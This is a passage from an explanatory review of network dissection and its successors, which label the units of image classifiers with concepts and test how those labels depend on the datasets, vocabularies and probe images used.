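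The images, the labels and both thresholds were the same before and after the rotation, so most matches depend on how the network arranges information among its units, not on the vocabulary alone. But about a fifth of the unique detectors remained, so some labels match even random mixtures of units. A few matches in a layer are therefore weak evidence that training gave its units distinct roles.

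Batch normalization, a training technique that rescales the activations in each layer, also greatly reduced the number of detectors in an AlexNet, though it raised the network's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 percent. Bau and colleagues suspected that the technique lets the network rotate its units more easily during training.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) later repeated the rotation test in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* and found that the result depends on the design of the network. They focused on the activation function, which many networks apply to each unit separately, usually by setting negative numbers to zero. This step treats single units differently from mixtures of units, so it favors patterns that line up with single units during training.

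In a standard ResNet-50, which has this step at the tested layer, rotation again reduced the number of detectors. The number didn't fall in a version without the step at that layer, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks the step there. Both of these networks had far fewer matched concepts than the standard ResNet-50 before rotation. For layers like these, the label of a single unit is no more meaningful than the label of a random mixture of units.

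### Does Broden favor networks trained on Places?

The rotation test compares a network with a rotated copy of itself, so it can't show whether Broden is fair to networks trained on different images. Broden may favor networks trained on Places, because ADE20K, one of its sources, shares a scene list and photographs with Places. Training on Places also encourages units to detect objects that help distinguish scenes such as rooms and streets, and ADE20K's annotator labeled those objects in detail.

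An ImageNet network learns other distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, which Broden's labels may not capture. Several units that respond to different breeds could all be labeled "dog" and count as one unique detector. Broden may therefore exaggerate the lead of the Places networks, but this is an inference from how the datasets were built, and Bau and colleagues didn't test it.

Broden probably didn't create the Places network's lead in object detectors. The strongest evidence for this is a 2015 study in which workers named units without a fixed list and also found more object units in the Places network. Zhou and colleagues had drawn the images for that study in roughly equal numbers from SUN and ImageNet, so the ImageNet network had plenty of familiar material. But the study compared only two networks, both AlexNets, and it can't show how much of the gap measured with Broden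 comes from the choice of images and labels. The scene detectors are the most doubtful part of the comparison, because all of Broden's scene labels come from ADE20K.

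## How the choice of labels and images changes what dissection finds

A unit scores badly when Broden lacks a concept that matches it, so Bau and colleagues planned to add more concepts in later versions. The added concepts would supply missing labels, but a unit's label also depends on which images the network processes and how often each concept appears in them.

### How people rated the labels

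Bau and colleagues checked their automatic labels for an AlexNet trained on Places against names that workers had written freely in 2015. Raters on Mechanical Turk saw 15 images for each unit, with the most activating areas highlighted, and judged whether a word or phrase described most of those areas. According to Zhou and colleagues, human-written and automatic labels appeared in random order, and raters didn't know which was which. The comparison covers only interpretable units, meaning those whose human-written name the raters had confirmed.

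| Layer | Units people could interpret | Human-written labels rated descriptive | Dissection labels rated descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Leaving out units without a confirmed human name probably makes the human labels look better, but it doesn't explain why raters rejected most of dissection's labels in the first layer. In the fifth layer, the gap was widest for textures, where raters accepted 39 percent of dissection's labels and 96 percent of the human ones. For objects, they accepted 75 and 90 percent. For scenes, dissection did slightly better than people, with 86 percent against 81, though that comparison covered only 21 units.

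Like the precision scores of 2015, these ratings cover only the images that activate a unit most. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that the ratings also don't test whether everything that fits the label activates the unit.

### The nearest available label

Some of dissection's labels seem to stand in for a word missing from its label set. People described one fourth-layer unit as responding to "horizontal lines", and dissection labeled it "crosswalk". It gave the label "chequered" to another unit that people had named "windows". Both labels make some sense, since a crosswalk is made of parallel lines and a wall of windows looks like a grid. But someone who read only "crosswalk" would think the network had learned to find road markings, and wouldn't expect the unit to respond to window blinds.

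Broden has the texture labels "lined" and "banded", but applies them only to whole photographs from the texture collection. Lines in a street scene don't get these labels, while crosswalks are outlined, which may be why "crosswalk" scored higher.

Missing labels can't fully explain the poor ratings in the first layer. People named one first-layer unit "green" and another "blue", but dissection labeled them "veined" and "sky", even though Broden has labels for both colors. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor ratings to Broden's limited range of colors and textures. The limit that a concept's size places on IoU may also have contributed, since a unit's IoU can barely exceed 0.04 for a color that covers a tenth of all pixels.

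### One network, two sets of images

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how much the images matter. They dissected the same Places365-trained ResNet-18 twice, once with Broden's 19,733 ADE20K images and once with its 10,103 Pascal images. Both sets have labels for objects and parts. Of the 123 units they compared, 60 received very different names. The table shows some of their examples, with the IoU of each label.

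| Unit | Label from Pascal | Label from ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | potted plant (0.194) | plant (0.082) |
| 435 | airplane (0.189) | runway (0.071) |
| 239 | horse (0.171) | pool table (0.069) |
| 446 | tv (0.086) | pool table (0.193) |
| 257 | bus (0.279) | tent (0.042) |

The first two pairs are close in meaning, or at least name things that appear together. The other three have little in common, yet every score is above 0.04. A researcher who used only one set of images would therefore have had no reason to suspect a problem.

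Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether a unit might respond to both horses and pool tables, but found that the label from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other. They suspect that the labels differ because objects appear more often in one dataset than in the other. Dogs, for example, are in 12.0 percent of the Pascal images (about 1,200) and 0.5 percent of the ADE20K images (about 100).

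Dissection makes this worse by using the probe images themselves to set the threshold for a strong response. As a result, 0.5 percent of a unit's positions always count as strong, even if the images contain almost nothing that the unit learned to detect. If the images include few horses, a horse unit's strongest responses have to fall on something else, and the unit may be labeled for that instead.

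Ramaswamy and colleagues also found this problem with a method that represents each concept as a direction in the network's activations, a weighted mix of many units. For 32 fairly common concepts, the directions found with ADE20K and with Pascal were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction. Each direction still identified its concept reasonably well in images from the dataset used to find it.

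They advise choosing probe images that resemble the network's training images, but concede that this is hard because few datasets have the necessary labels. Matching the images to each network would give its units better names, but detector counts from networks tested on different images can't be compared fairly. Their own dissection experiment used a single scene network, so the share of units that change names could be quite different in other networks.

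Broden's labels may be a poor match for networks trained on ImageNet. Oikarinen and colleagues tested labels for units in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by correlating each unit's activations across images with the probability that its label applied to each image. They estimated the probabilities with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. Network dissection's labels had an average correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.24 for the best single-concept method. The researchers think Broden's labels did poorly because they don't include concepts such as animal species. They suggest the labels might do better on networks trained on Places.

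### Are the concepts harder to recognize than the scenes?

A network can recognize bathrooms by their toilets and bathtubs only if it can recognize toilets and bathtubs. To test whether a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet can recognize the concepts in Broden, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a simple linear model to predict each concept from the network's features. They scored the predictions by average precision, which is high when the images ranked most likely to contain a concept do contain it, and normalized the scores so that common concepts had no advantage.

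The median score was 7.6 percent for Broden's concepts and 37.5 percent for the Places365 scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 percent. The five concepts that another method used to explain it all scored lower, from 39.9 percent for "toilet" to 9.6 percent for "screen door".

This casts doubt on explanations that treat every labeled object as a step toward recognizing the scene. It doesn't show that dissection's labels are wrong, because dissection names a unit only after finding that its responses overlap with the concept, and the median includes many concepts that might never pass that test. The comparison is also uneven. The scene scores came from a network trained on more than a million Places365 images, while some Broden concepts have only a few dozen examples. Small objects and incorrect labels would also lower the concept scores.

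At least one dataset derived from Broden contains incorrect labels. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a repackaged version with 170 concepts and cropped images. When SigLIP struggled to recognize some concepts, they inspected the worst cases by hand and found that the images were mislabeled. They dropped 27 concepts, including "clock", "eye", "mouth" and "street". This doesn't give an error rate for the original Broden, because the cropping and repackaging may have introduced some of the mistakes, and the team didn't count the mislabeled images or check a random sample of concepts.

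### Combining labels

In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas responded to the limits of a fixed list of labels by extending dissection to search for labels combined with "and", "or" and "and not", such as "cat or dog". This helps describe units that respond to several unrelated things. It can also join categories that an annotator's rule has separated, such as potted plants and cut flowers.

Combinations still use Broden's words and outlines, so they can't express anything that Broden doesn't label. A higher IoU is also weak evidence of a better explanation, because a search over combinations has far more candidates and can keep the original single label if no combination scores higher. In the SigLIP test by Oikarinen and colleagues, combinations raised the average correlation only from 0.12 to 0.14.

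Longer explanations are also harder to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which concepts from a list were present in a photograph. People found 72 percent of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts, but 57 percent when it had 32. The experiment used weighted lists of concepts rather than logical combinations, which usually have only three concepts.

### Replacing the outlines with a model

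Also in 2020, Bau, Torralba and others replaced the human outlines with a segmentation model, a network that assigns a label to every pixel. This lets researchers use probe images that nobody has outlined, including images like those used to train the network being dissected. But the model can assign only the labels it was trained with, and the masks include its mistakes.

CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng introduced in 2023, doesn't need masks. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to score how well each word fits each image, then picks the word whose scores best match the unit's responses. It still needs a list of candidate words, but any list will do, as will any collection of images. In the SigLIP test its average correlation was 0.19, well above dissection's 0.12, although a test scored by one image-text model may favor labels chosen by another.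 Without masks, CLIP-Dissect can't check whether a unit responds to a lamp or to the table beneath it.

### Letting users choose the words

In 2025, Biagio La Rosa and Leilani Gilpin's *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* introduced a method that uses outlines again but doesn't need a fixed list of labels. A segmentation model accepts any words a user types and marks the pixels that fit each one. A search then looks for the combination of up to three words that best matches the unit. The method divides each unit's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and labels each range separately, instead of considering only the strongest responses.

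They first checked whether the model's masks were good enough to replace human ones. They labeled 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using ADE20K's validation images and its own list of words. In the strongest range, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with human masks. In the weakest range, it was 0.212 with the model's masks and 0.219 with human masks, but the labels there mean little because the search tends to assign the same common word to many units.

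Both versions used the same words, so the experiment tests the masks, not the benefit of choosing words freely. The higher IoU doesn't show that the model's outlines are more accurate, since each version was scored against its own masks. In the strongest range, the two versions shared only 56 percent of their labels. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what was probably the same object. Others were the model's mistakes, such as labeling upright tanks as arcade machines.

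The advantage of free words is clearer where no suitable labels exist. La Rosa and Gilpin took a ResNet-50 trained to tell bird species apart and labeled its units using ADE20K's images and human-drawn outlines. Some units appeared to detect pool tables, with an IoU of 0.328, or cars, with 0.22. The units may well respond to these objects, but that reveals little about how the network distinguishes birds. When the labels came from bird photographs and words for species, colors and body parts, participants rated their relevance at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 1.51 for the labels from ADE20K.

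Users can also add words after seeing the first results. One unit in the Places network responded to shop windows, for which ADE20K has no label, so its explanation consisted of words for brand names. After the researchers added the missing words, the new labels appeared in the explanation and the IoU rose. This fills a gap in the vocabulary without anyone drawing new outlines, but somebody still has to look at the images and think of the right word, as the workers did in 2015.

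### Asking a language model for labels

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) automated that step. Its program starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. A language model generates a new label from these names and their scores. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the label's score. After ten rounds, the language model generates a final, broader label, and the program returns whichever label scored highest.

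On average, 25 percent of units ended up with a label proposed by the language model. One unit started with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting". The remaining 75 percent kept an ImageNet class name, either because the original list was good enough or because the search found nothing better in ten rounds.

This method picks the label whose generated pictures activate the unit most, which may not be the label that best describes the unit's behavior on photographs. The team therefore repeated the SigLIP test on real images. LINE had the highest correlation overall, but on both networks trained on Places it came second to an earlier method in which language models describe the images that activate a unit most.

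The team also used an image editor to remove the labeled object from photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the matching unit's activation close to zero, which is more direct evidence than overlap or correlation. However, the editor sometimes failed to remove the object or altered other parts of the picture.

### What open vocabularies still depend on

Even when a method can use any words as labels, its results still depend on the images. The bird network would still respond to something in a collection of living rooms, and an open vocabulary would only give that response a more precise name. LINE avoids a fixed set of probe images, but its search depends on the names it starts with. It never found a label for a unit that responded to graduation clothes. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this partly to the unrelated ImageNet names it began with.

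The labeling models also have gaps. La Rosa and Gilpin found units that responded to visual patterns with no good match in either ADE20K's words or the segmentation model, and they expect better segmentation models will be needed. LINE can't test a label that its image generator can't draw, so it is poorly suited to medical scans and satellite images.

A unit's label can also change when the selection of images changes only slightly. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this by drawing 100 random samples from the probe images. Each sample was as large as the original set, but some images appeared several times and others not at all. They relabeled the units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with each sample.

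Network dissection's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's, perhaps because dissection uses the location of each response. CLIP-Dissect produced more varied and more abstract labels, including "fostering" and "bibliographic", but it also found some plausible ones that dissection missed, such as "birding".

The same paper has a formula for how far a measured score may be from its true value because of the choice of images. For a version of IoU that counts images instead of pixels, the error is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

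$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $|C|$ is the number of labels on the list and $n$ is the number of images that contain the concept, activate the unit strongly, or both. With 1,000 such images and 95 percent confidence, the limit is 0.073 for Broden's 1,197 concepts and 0.082 for a list of 20,000 words. A much longer list therefore adds little error to each score.

Near-synonyms are probably a bigger problem. If "sofa" and "couch" are both on the list and score almost the same, a small change in the images can switch the label from one to the other. A count of changed labels treats this harmless switch the same as a serious one, such as a switch between "horse" and "pool table".

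A stable label can still be wrong. If the vocabulary lacks the right word, dissection may choose the same substitute in every sample. Yan and colleagues also offer a method that returns a short list of candidate labels with a guaranteed minimum probability of including the right one, but the guarantee holds only if the right concept is in the vocabulary.
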